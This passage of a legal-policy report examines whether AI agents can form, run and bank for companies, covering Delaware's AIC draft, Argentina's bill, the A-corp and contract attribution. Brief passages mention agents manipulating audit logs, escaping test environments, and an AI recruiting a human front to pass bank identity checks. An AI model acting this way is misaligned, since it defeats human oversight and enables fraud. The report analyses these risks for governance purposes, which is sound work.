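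That judge would have reasons to say no. An operating agreement is a contract among members, and it is odd for one to go on governing a company after every party has left. The judge could also hold that the 90-day rule exists to end companies that nobody owns. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, which rules out an all-AI board, but an LLC doesn't need directors. A human director could approve everything the AI recommended, but she would owe the corporation duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders could sue her for neglecting them.

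Even if the judge said yes, the operating agreement would have to specify which AI is in charge, which raises the thick identity problem again. If the agreement names a model, the company loses its manager when the developer retires that model. If it names whoever holds a private key, a thief who copies the key can run the company. If it names "the system and its successors", somebody must decide what counts as a successor, and the company has no members left to do it.

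### AI that nobody owns

An AI could also lose its owner without any legal planning. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a program that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter and collects the payments. If the record of who owns the program disappears, it keeps running.

Fagan worries mainly about tax. An ownerless program that prepares tax returns could undercut firms such as H&R Block because nobody would pay tax on its income. Owners might then disown their software but keep using it. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a related case, in which one AI agent creates another without human instructions, and suggested that nobody owns the new agent.

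Fagan thinks ordinary property law can determine who owns the AI. If the AI can be traced to its creator, Fagan would generally apply accession, the doctrine by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. He would also apply it if the AI is untraceable but sits on a server that only one person or firm uses. On a large cloud service, he would give the AI to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody, much as a fisherman owns the fish he catches. If capturing the AI isn't worth the effort, a government or charity could pay a bounty.

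On this view, an AI that outlived its owner would be open to capture by others rather than independent, and a larger wallet would give people more reason to try. They would first have to decrypt the software, though. The protected processors that Xu recommends for storing keys would make that much harder, and under Fagan's rule nobody owns the software until someone succeeds. The rule would also apply less often if Bayern is right, because a memberless company, though it has no owner itself, could own the software that runs it.

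### Manfred

In May 2026, according to a CoinDesk report relayed by La Nación, an AI agent called Manfred created its own company in the United States. It had a tax number, a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Justice Conder, founder of ClawBank, which built the agent, told CoinDesk that, as far as the firm knew, no AI had previously started and completed the legal formation of its own corporation.

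Later accounts made bigger claims. Claw Times reports that no human told Manfred what to do at any step, and that Manfred owns the company, an LLC. The second claim is almost certainly wrong, because a member of an LLC has to be a natural or legal person, and Manfred is neither. The article also says that a human has to co-sign the initial filing.

The tax number is the clearest evidence that a human was involved. To get one, a company files Form SS-4 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and must name a "responsible party", the individual who controls the company and its money. Since 2019, the responsible party has had to be a natural person with a taxpayer number, unless the applicant is a government body. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) acknowledges this requirement, although it calls the filing a category-creating event. The form therefore either named a human as the person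 in control or was false.

BlockEden.xyz also reports that the number came back in seconds. The IRS issues these numbers automatically to online applicants, so the speed doesn't mean an official considered whether an AI could form a company. The number identifies a taxpayer but doesn't confer legal personality. The IRS also issues them to dead people's estates.

Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor and would be liable for its broken contracts and any harm it caused. The post is on a personal blog and gives no specific source for this. A guarantee also normally covers only the debts listed in it, so his liability may be narrower than the post suggests. But the IRS rule alone disproves the claim that no human was involved, whether or not he guaranteed anything.

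Manfred may well have filled in and submitted the forms without help, which would be a real achievement in computer use. On social media it could call itself Manfred Macx, after a character in a novel, and use a picture of the fictional television presenter Max Headroom (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*), but the tax form still needed a real person.

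### What Meow leaves to the human

Three weeks before the Manfred announcement, the San Francisco start-up Meow began selling a similar service that made the human's role explicit. Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, announced on 9 April that agents could use Meow to open a business account, issue cards and send money. Meow later added company formation. The Miami Herald wrote that banks had always wanted a human to sign and that this barrier had just been removed.

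An AI agent can't open a business bank account with Meow without a human. In Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, the agent signs up with a business email address, fetches the passcode from the inbox, and sends a link to the human who owns the business. The owner then enters her social security number, photographs her driving licence and takes a selfie. Meow says this is the one step that requires a human, "by design, not by limitation".

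The human usually stays involved after the account opens. By default, the human must approve each payment an agent requests, according to Meow's *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent*. A business can loosen these controls. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* gives the example of an online shop that sets high transfer limits and few approval steps. An agent with those settings might run the account for months without asking anyone, but the account would still belong to the business, and the bank would have the owner's licence on file.

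Meow and ClawBank probably differ more in how they describe their agents' work than in the work itself. In both cases, an agent fills out forms for a company that has a human behind it. Meow presents this as saving the human some paperwork, while ClawBank presents it as creating an independent company.

### Why the bank matters more than the registry

Registering a US company requires little identification. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming ask a new LLC for its name and the details of a registered agent, who receives legal papers on its behalf. Neither state asks who owns it. Congress tried to collect this information through a law that would have made most small companies report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, and the exemption still applied in January 2026. Some foreign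 companies still have to report.

Banks have to ask for much more. Under the federal customer identification rule, a bank collects a new customer's name, address and identification number, and then checks them. The banking software firm Synctera explains that the bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. For a company, this typically means seeing proof of its formation. A separate rule on beneficial ownership requires the bank to find out which humans are behind a company when it first becomes a customer. Vantage Bank's *Who's Behind the Business?* explains that banks usually ask for details of everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and of one person who controls it, such as the chief executive.

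This second rule is a serious problem for Bayern's memberless company. The company could truthfully say that nobody owns 25% of it, as many ordinary firms can. But even then the bank needs a human in control, and an AI can't fill that role. Chase's *#1 Choice for Small Business Banking* also lists among its requirements a document naming an LLC's current members or managers. Bayern's company has no members, and its manager isn't a person.

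The table compares the checks on an ordinary company formed in the United States.

| Who checks | What they need to know about people | Effect on an AI without a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware or Wyoming registry | A registered agent's details, but not the owners | Needs a signatory and a willing registered agent |
| FinCEN's ownership register | Nothing, since the 2025 exemption | None |
| IRS, for a tax number | One natural person who controls the company | Can't truthfully complete the form |
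| Bank | Every owner of 25% or more, and one human in control | Can't open an account |
| Meow | The owner's social security number, licence and selfie | Can't finish signing up |

Bayern, cited by Fagan, points out that an account doesn't technically need a person's name on it. A bank could let anyone who knew the passcode spend the money, and cryptocurrency wallets already work much like this. Regulation stops banks from doing so, and a bank that ignored the rules would risk a large fine.

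Other businesses rely on the bank's identity checks. A hosting company or domain registrar that takes card payments can do fairly light checks because a bank has usually identified the cardholder. An AI that can't get a bank account therefore has trouble buying from many companies that never ask for a passport.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that the models it tested struggled with identity checks. An AI that passed these checks with better forgeries still wouldn't have an identity of its own. An account it opened with a stolen licence would be in the victim's name, and the bank could freeze the money as soon as it noticed the fraud.

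An AI would do better to find a willing human. That person could take the selfie for the bank's identity check, hand over the login and never look at the account again. The bank's records would show a real person who had passed every check, and the AI could use that person's legal identity for as long as they cooperated. Criminals already recruit people to open accounts this way. The person could face prosecution if they falsely told the bank that they controlled the company.

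Some governments are considering company forms designed for AI. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a Delaware proposal that would give an agent its own legal entity inside a supervised trial. Argentina's president wants to allow companies in which human shareholders are optional. A new company form would remove the doubt about step four of Bayern's plan. But Delaware can't change federal banking rules, so a company formed under its proposal would still need to give an American bank the name of a human who controls it.

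## Proposals to create companies run by AI

Bayern's memberless company depends on a judge accepting a gap in laws written with humans in mind. Argentina's government and a group of officials and lawyers in Delaware have instead drafted company rules that provide for AI management, and Arbel and colleagues have proposed a design called the A-corp. The Argentine, Delaware and A-corp proposals all keep a human or an ordinary company behind the AI, but they differ in what that sponsor has to pay for and when it is liable for harm.

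### Argentina's automated company

In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill to create "non-human corporations", which he described in the *Financial Times* as companies that could run without human employees. But corporate lawyers told Reuters, in a July story carried by CNA, that the bill's "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee operations. Administrators could let AI make decisions but would still have to supervise the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, said automated companies already exist in some forms, citing supermarkets without cashiers.

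The bill also provides for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote on proposals with digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, even a DAO without human shareholders would need a human legal representative to sign anything that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Stanciuc adds that AI agents could own such a company. That seems doubtful unless the bill also makes AI agents legal persons, because shares are property and their owner must be legally able to hold them. A company with no owner is easier to imagine, since many charitable foundations already have none.

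If an automated company's AI causes damage, the company pays. According to Minutouno's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs en la mira*, more than thirty civil society groups object that Article 14, which creates the automated company, leaves a single nominal representative as a front. The lawyers who spoke to Reuters see human oversight in the same bill. Both could be right, because a law can require a human representative without ensuring that this person supervises the AI. The duty to supervise at least gives a court grounds to rule against an administrator who neglected it, though a victim gains little if the administrator has no money.

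The bill has moved slowly. The Senate was debating it by 24 June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). In August the government decided to amend it after weeks of objections, mainly to the rules on automated companies, as El Día's *Reformar las reformas* reports. Patricia Bullrich, a senator from Milei's party, promised that the bill would require physical representatives. By mid-September the bill was still in committee and the government's changes hadn't appeared, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. By then the NGOs wanted the Senate to delete Article 14 and the DAO chapter.

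### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal is more detailed. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, and test it in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which regulators can waive some rules. It would work like this:

1. A Delaware company or similar entity applies with a testing plan, a plan for winding down, and proof that it and the AIC will have enough capital. It swears that it is technically able to terminate its AI agent.
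2. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice decides, normally within 30 days.
3. The applicant forms the AIC, becomes its only member, puts in cash and names an AI agent as manager.
4. The AIC tells each business partner who its member is, when the test will end and where to complain, and only then starts dealing with them.
5. The test finishes within 24 months. The sandbox lasts 30 months, and the Act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it.

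An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. During the trial, however, it could deal only with organisations, not individuals, so Luna's gift shop would not qualify. The translation business might qualify if it sold only to manufacturers.

The AIC would own its property, and the member would own the right to its profits. The member could change the AI's training and abilities, replace it, or dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC lost its manager, the member would have to name a new AI within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. The AI could decide to pay a distribution to the member, but only the member could bring a lawsuit in the company's name. However, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction".

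The rules would also block Bayern's plan, because an AIC with no members would dissolve. A member that went bankrupt or ceased to exist would automatically lose its membership. The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC immediately on reasonable suspicion of a violation, and a creditor could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it.

### Who pays when an AIC loses money

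The member has to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and the AIC owes suppliers $30,000. It then needs more than $80,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash. If the AI buys stock it can't sell and assets fall to $70,000, the member has to add just over $10,000. A creditor can enforce this duty if the member doesn't pay.

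Under the account test, an AIC's manager is no more independent than Luna, because the member covers shortfalls and takes what is left at the end.

Large claims are harder to predict. The Delaware General Assembly draft protects a member from the AIC's debts unless the AIC lacked enough capital when the harm occurred, or the member used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or knowingly or carelessly let it trade outside its stated purpose. But a $5 million judgment would leave the AIC short of capital, and the member must contribute whatever is needed to restore that capital. Read literally, this top-up rule could make the member pay the whole judgment, which the liability rule is supposed to prevent. A court would probably try to preserve the limited liability, but the draft doesn't clearly settle the conflict. Critics who call the AIC a liability shield are assuming that the liability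 rule would override the top-up rule.

### Delaware's politics

The AIC bill is still a draft. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. State representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee that worked on it, said that the state's wider AI Commission still had questions, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Lawmakers return in January 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths majority in each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

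In late October James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for all the state's documents on the policy by 9 November. Comer worried that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Meyer questioned why a congressman was writing to him so close to an election, and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Comer's letter also mentioned the state's partnership with Norm Ai, a legal AI company that Nay founded and runs. Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September.

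Delaware has a financial reason to want new kinds of company. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) puts the state's income from company fees and taxes at more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. It also reports that the Secretary of State has named income from AICs as part of the rationale. The trial itself would raise little, since even 20,000 AICs paying the proposed annual tax of $1,000 would add only one per cent to that $2 billion.

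Fasken also describes limits encoded in the AI and checks it must perform before acting. The June draft contains neither, so legislators may see a different text in January.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, to provide both thin and thick identity. It would be a legal person, like an ordinary company. Identifiable humans would have to own it, but AIs would run it.

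Each A-corp would be controlled through a unique, secure digital certificate. The owners would give it to a top-level AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to order supplies but not to borrow money. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Anyone dealing with an AI could therefore check which company it was acting for, and a court could trace the action to the company's owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

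Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from competition for resources. AIs need money and compute for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. They argue that a manager would therefore share control only with AIs whose goals match its own, since a subordinate with other aims might spend the company's money on them. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would behave as coherent agents and take care to avoid liability for damages, even if none of the AIs inside them cared about the law.

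This argument depends on failing companies closing, but the experiments so far suggest that sponsors may keep them open. Andon Labs' café stayed open for months with very low sales. Delaware's top-up rule would have a similar effect, because a member of a badly run AIC would have to either restore its funds or close it. The rule would protect creditors but weaken the selection that is meant to produce well-organised A-corps.

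The certificate also works better for contracts than for wrongs. A supplier can refuse an order that lacks one, but an AI that breaks into a neighbour's wifi has no reason to present its certificate, so investigators would still have to work out which company it belonged to. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough. A legal mandate would help most if it also covered the firms that sell compute, because an AI without a certificate would then struggle to run.

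The table compares the three designs.

| | Argentina's bill | Delaware's AIC | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Shareholders or token holders, though a DAO may have no human shareholders | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial | Identifiable humans |
| Who funds it | Its founders and investors | The member, which must also top it up | Presumably its owners at first, then its own earnings |
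| Who answers for harm | The company; its administrators must supervise the AI, and a DAO's promoter has unlimited liability at formation | The AIC, and in some cases the member | The A-corp, and owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm |
| Who can stop it | Presumably its owners or a court, as with other companies | The member, the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery | Presumably its owners, or a court that takes its assets |

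### States that deny AI personhood

Some US states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

These laws probably wouldn't prevent a company from having an AI manager. In all three designs the company is the legal person, and the AI only acts for it. The Delaware draft calls an AI agent a "person", but only when referring to it as manager. Utah has both such a law and a programme that lets businesses experiment with AI under relaxed rules.

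Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, went further and would ban AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The ban on holding these roles matters more here because it would block an AI-run company even if nobody claimed the AI was a person. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of 2026, when the legislative session ends.

### Whether a new legal form makes AI easier to hold to account

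Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not legislators approve, so the law should give these agents a legal form that courts recognise. An AIC would have a name, a registered address, a pool of money and a record of its actions. A victim would know whom to sue, and officials could shut the company down. They expect that without such a form, the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

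Critics think this leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is for human-run companies to keep using AI. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*. A customer whom Luna overcharges can already sue Andon Labs. The argument about offshore activity is also weaker than it appears, since an operator who wants anonymity is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

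The AIC would still have some features that an ordinary company with an AI manager lacks. The manager would have to document every action in a signed record. The draft would also presume that the AI knows any fact it can derive from its training and intends the consequences a prudent person would foresee. These presumptions address a real gap, because many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, and a company could otherwise argue that no human in it knew anything. Fasken thinks it is uncertain how they would work in practice.

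The activity record is less reassuring because the AI that regulators want to check would write it. Fasken points to recent incidents in which agents manipulated records and audit logs. Griffith says an attorney would review the logs, but the attorney would see only what the agent had left in them. Payment records from banks and suppliers would be better evidence because the agent can't easily change them. Most of what participants submit to regulators would also be exempt from public disclosure.

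Delaware's sandbox has a related weakness, because it relies on the applicant's promise that it can terminate the agent, which holds only if the technical controls work. After reports that AI agents had escaped from test environments, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware subcommittee, replied that those were sealed computing systems and that his was a legal framework, comparing the difference to that between a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is fair, but the legal framework still depends on technical controls to stop an agent.

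### Deterrence without a human manager

A human manager who approves a dangerous shortcut might lose her job or go to prison, and her conscience may also restrain her. If an AI makes the decision, the penalty falls on the company's assets and perhaps on the member. Frank Burns, a Delaware state representative, expects the liability protection to encourage owners to use riskier models. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, fears "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

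Patibanda-Sanchez replies that Delaware is trying to define who is liable rather than shield anyone from liability. The comparison with an ordinary LLC partly supports her. An LLC's owners already have limited liability, and Delaware doesn't require them to contribute a minimum amount of capital or replenish it after losses. On paper, an AIC's owner has more duties. Victims do lose the chance to sue a human manager who personally committed fraud or hurt someone, but this happens whenever an AI replaces a human manager, whether in an AIC or an ordinary company.

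The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised Milei's plan on similar grounds, warning that giving AI too much power may reduce corporate accountability. Milei's office defended the bill as a way to attract investment, although it acknowledged that no company had yet committed any. The concern about power goes beyond unpaid damages, because legal personality lets a company buy other companies, hire lawyers and, in the United States, spend money on political campaigns. An AI that managed a rich company could do all of this in the company's name. Delaware's draft limits the danger somewhat by confining each AIC to a stated purpose and preventing one AIC from being the member of another. These limits matter most if the member is watching, but a member who receives good profits may have little reason to interfere.

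### How cheap companies defeat capital requirements

Minimum capital requirements are supposed to ensure that an AI-run company can pay for the harm it causes. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) sets out an economic argument against relying on them, made by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. The requirements are weakened because an owner can create AI companies at almost no cost, and separately because many of these companies will use the same model.

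In an illustrative case, an owner has 100 AI agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million accident, and the law requires $10,000 of capital per agent. If one company runs all the agents, it holds $1 million and can pay for an accident in full. If the owner sets up 100 companies with one agent each, the total capital is the same, but a victim can reach only the $10,000 in the company whose agent caused the accident. Even 20 companies with five agents each would each hold only $50,000, so the owner would still avoid 95% of the loss.

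Splitting the business also gives its owner less reason to pay for safety. Suppose a $2,000 safety check would halve an agent's annual accident risk, from 1% to 0.5%, preventing an average of $5,000 in harm a year. A single company with $1 million at stake would buy the check because it prevents more harm than it costs. An owner with only $10,000 at stake in each company would save an average of $50 a year and skip the check.

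Now suppose that the agents share a model, and that instead of separate accidents there is a 1% chance each year of a defect that makes all 100 fail at once. The average harm is still $1 million a year, but it comes as a $100 million disaster about once a century. The companies' combined capital would cover 1% of it. Insurance normally uses premiums from companies that had no accidents to pay the claims against those that did, which doesn't help when all the companies have claims in the same year.

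The developer is best placed to fix the defect, but Zucca finds that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares this to securitisation, in which a bank sells the loans it has made and may have to keep as little as 5% of the risk. If the developer in the example had to cover 5% of the $99 million that the companies couldn't pay, it would lose about $5 million. Zucca argues that the developer should cover nearly the whole amount.

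Stricter capital rules can fail to cover rare disasters. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the shared defect had a 0.4% chance of occurring each year, that standard would not cover it, and a developer who cut the risk to 0.1% would get no reduction in required capital. Zucca would instead add up liability across all companies under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to pay for the harm.

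Delaware's draft sets no limit on how many AICs an owner can have, and it leaves the developer's liability to ordinary law. During the trial the committee could reject an owner who applied for a hundred, so the lack of a limit would become a serious problem mainly if Delaware made the AIC permanent and easy to form. The top-up rule would help victims only if the member had money, and the member may itself be an LLC.

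### Whether personhood is needed at all

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. She notes in her abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, that law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. These all acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace, whereas an AI agent can act without a human officeholder.

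She considers agents that one firm builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are different but known, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. She then applies five kinds of liability to each, including negligence and product liability. All five fail for the untraceable agents because there is no one to hold responsible. Declaring such an agent a legal person would let a claimant name it in a lawsuit, but there would still be no representative to answer the suit, no assets to collect and no way to stop the agent.

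Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, proof that somebody can pay for harm, records kept throughout their existence, and a means of suspending them. Delaware's AIC already has versions of several of these, since it must have a registered agent, capital and a human contact, and officials can suspend it. Delaware could impose the same conditions on any ordinary LLC that let an AI run its business, which supports her claim that personhood isn't necessary.

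A new source of legal identity would matter most to her untraceable agents, but the Argentine and Delaware plans offer them very little. An AI that has outlived its owner has no promoter to accept unlimited liability under the Argentine plan and no member to fund it under the Delaware one. It also couldn't apply for the trial, because the application requires a sponsor to swear that it can switch the AI off.

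## The power to contract, and who is bound

An AI can reach an agreement without having its own company. When a shopper orders a book online, the bookshop's computer usually accepts the order before any employee sees it. A court would still enforce the contract against the bookshop.

"An AI made a contract" can mean three things. Software may have produced the agreement, by drafting the terms or by sending the offer and the acceptance. It may have bound someone else, as a bookshop's computer binds the shop when it sells a book. Or it may have bound itself, so that it owes the customer the book and must pay damages if the book never arrives. US statutes have let software produce agreements and bind its users for more than 25 years, but no country's law yet lets an AI bind itself, because only a legal person can owe a debt.

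### Contracts that no human reads

A contract normally requires both sides to show that they intend to agree. This once raised doubt about whether an order placed by a computer could form a contract if no person knew about it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states, removed that doubt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

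The statute's term for such software is an "electronic agent", a program that can start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, who might agree by clicking a button she is free not to click. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and using it. In their example, a carmaker's computer orders parts, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment.

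The translation AI easily fits this definition. If it quotes $2,000 to translate a manual and the customer's purchasing software accepts, they have formed a contract that no human has read. Ordinary contract law still applies, so a court could find the terms too vague or set the contract aside because of a mistake.

However, the statute covers only dealings between "two or more persons", which include individuals, companies, estates, governments and "any other legal or commercial entity". Two AIs with nobody behind them probably couldn't form a contract under it, because the drafters defined electronic agents separately and called them tools with no will of their own. A bold lawyer might still argue that an AI with a business is a commercial entity. The drafters also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret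 the definition of an electronic agent to recognise the new abilities, though that would still fall far short of making the program a party to a contract.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce, and it applies in New York too. Under the Act, a court cannot reject a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (U.S. Code, 2011). An AI with a sponsor easily meets this condition, but if it has no sponsor, there may be no person to whom its actions can be attributed.

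### Whose act it is

Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay distinguish between status, which is whether the law treats something as a person, and attribution, which is whom the law treats as having performed an act. A parking machine has no legal status, but the ticket it sells still binds the car park's owner.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), focuses on attribution, meaning who is treated as having taken an automated system's actions. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The text, published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), covers unpredictable AI systems as well as simple programs. Like the American statutes, it prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed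 to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if she did not expect the result.

Under an optional rule in Article 8, a customer can't hold the sponsor to an action by her AI that she couldn't reasonably have expected, if the customer should have realised this. Suppose the translation AI quotes $2 for a 300-page manual instead of $2,000. The quote is still the sponsor's act, but the customer can't hold her to it. A quote of $1,500 would probably bind her, because the customer would have no reason to suspect an error.

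Deciding who "used" an AI can be hard when one firm builds it, another hosts it and a third puts it to work. The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All of these point to Andon Labs in the case of Luna, the AI shop manager.

These rules are less helpful if the owner who deployed the AI has died and it keeps trading. Nobody controls the AI, but the owner's estate may be entitled to the money. Since the American statute counts an estate as a person, a court could plausibly hold the estate to the AI's contracts. If nobody can trace the owner, there is no identifiable person for a court to bind. The AI isn't bound instead, because the guide treats automated systems as tools without legal personality.

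### Why a program isn't an agent in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. It treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

The difference matters when the AI exceeds its instructions. Suppose the sponsor forbids jobs worth more than $10,000, and a human employee accepts one for $50,000. The sponsor can argue that the employee had no authority, and she will often win unless her own conduct led the customer to think he did. If she wins, the customer can usually sue the employee for claiming authority he lacked. If an AI accepts the job, the customer has no employee to sue, and a court would be less likely to excuse the sponsor, since she chose the tool and its settings.

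This could be harsh on sponsors. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control, and that instructions to AI agents are becoming more general. They doubt that users will be able to reliably limit what an agent does, and they expect AI agents to need new rules on liability and authority.

Human agents also owe loyalty to the people they represent. If an agent buying art for a client takes a secret commission from the gallery, the client can claim the money. An AI shopping assistant owes its user no such duty, so the user would need a claim against the company that supplied it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have good ways to think about whether a program does what its user wants, but have neglected loyalty and the people on the other side of a deal.

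### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Many contract rules depend on what somebody knew, so they are hard to apply when two programs make the contract. The best-known case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, off from outside prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. Its software then placed automatic orders to close the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed funds. When it lacked market data, the program used by B2C2, a trading firm, asked for 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine's software accepted. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

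Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The program couldn't know anything in the sense the law requires, so the majority looked at the programmer who wrote it. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he had tried to exploit the mistake. The court considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place.

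Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that Quoine lost partly because the customers were mistaken about whether the platform would work properly, rather than about the price in the contract.

The programs in the case were deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output), so the programmer could in principle have predicted every trade. Nobody can do this for a system based on a large language model, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count instead. For example, the translation AI's working notes might record that a customer has confused the price per page with the price of the whole manual. If the AI closes the deal anyway and only human knowledge counts, the sponsor could keep a windfall she couldn't have kept if she had read the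 notes. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left the question to judges. Delaware's presumption that an AI knows what it can derive from its training is one attempt to answer it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled this out, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

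In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued, in effect, that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt, the customer, won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract, and other courts don't have to follow the decision.

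In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said by treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. If that argument had succeeded, Moffatt's claim would have been against a chatbot with no assets to pay it.

### What the other side needs besides a signature

A business that signs a contract with a stranger relies on having some recourse if the stranger breaks it, such as suing, seizing assets or warning other customers. An AI can produce a valid electronic signature in a second, but the signature doesn't give the business that recourse.

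Hadfield and Koh see legal identity as infrastructure that markets need before strangers will trade. In ancient Athens, a man had to be a registered citizen to enforce a contract in court. American firms register with a state so that they can sue and be sued, which makes both sides more willing to sign a contract. AI agents have no comparable system.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to assign legal responsibility for what AI agents do. A government could require every AI agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for everything the agent does. Registration would be the smaller change, but the rules would have to cover actions that nobody could have foreseen. Alternatively, legislators could make AI agents legal persons. Each agent would then need assets in its own name that a court could seize.

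Reputation can help where courts can't, as in Xu's plan for lending against an agent's past work. But someone has to decide how long to keep the records and whether one accident should exclude an agent forever. An agent might also erase or falsify its history. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which traders can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down if traders are long-lived, but it can survive if their lifespans are moderate. This is a bad sign for agents that could run indefinitely, although the result depends on the model's assumptions.

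### Recording what an agent may spend

A shop that sells to an AI agent today mainly wants proof that a human authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, provides this through digitally signed records called mandates. If the user won't be present when the agent buys, the process works roughly like this:

1. The user tells her agent what to buy and on what conditions, such as a printer for less than $300 by Friday.
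2. The agent puts the conditions into an intent mandate, which she signs with a cryptographic key.
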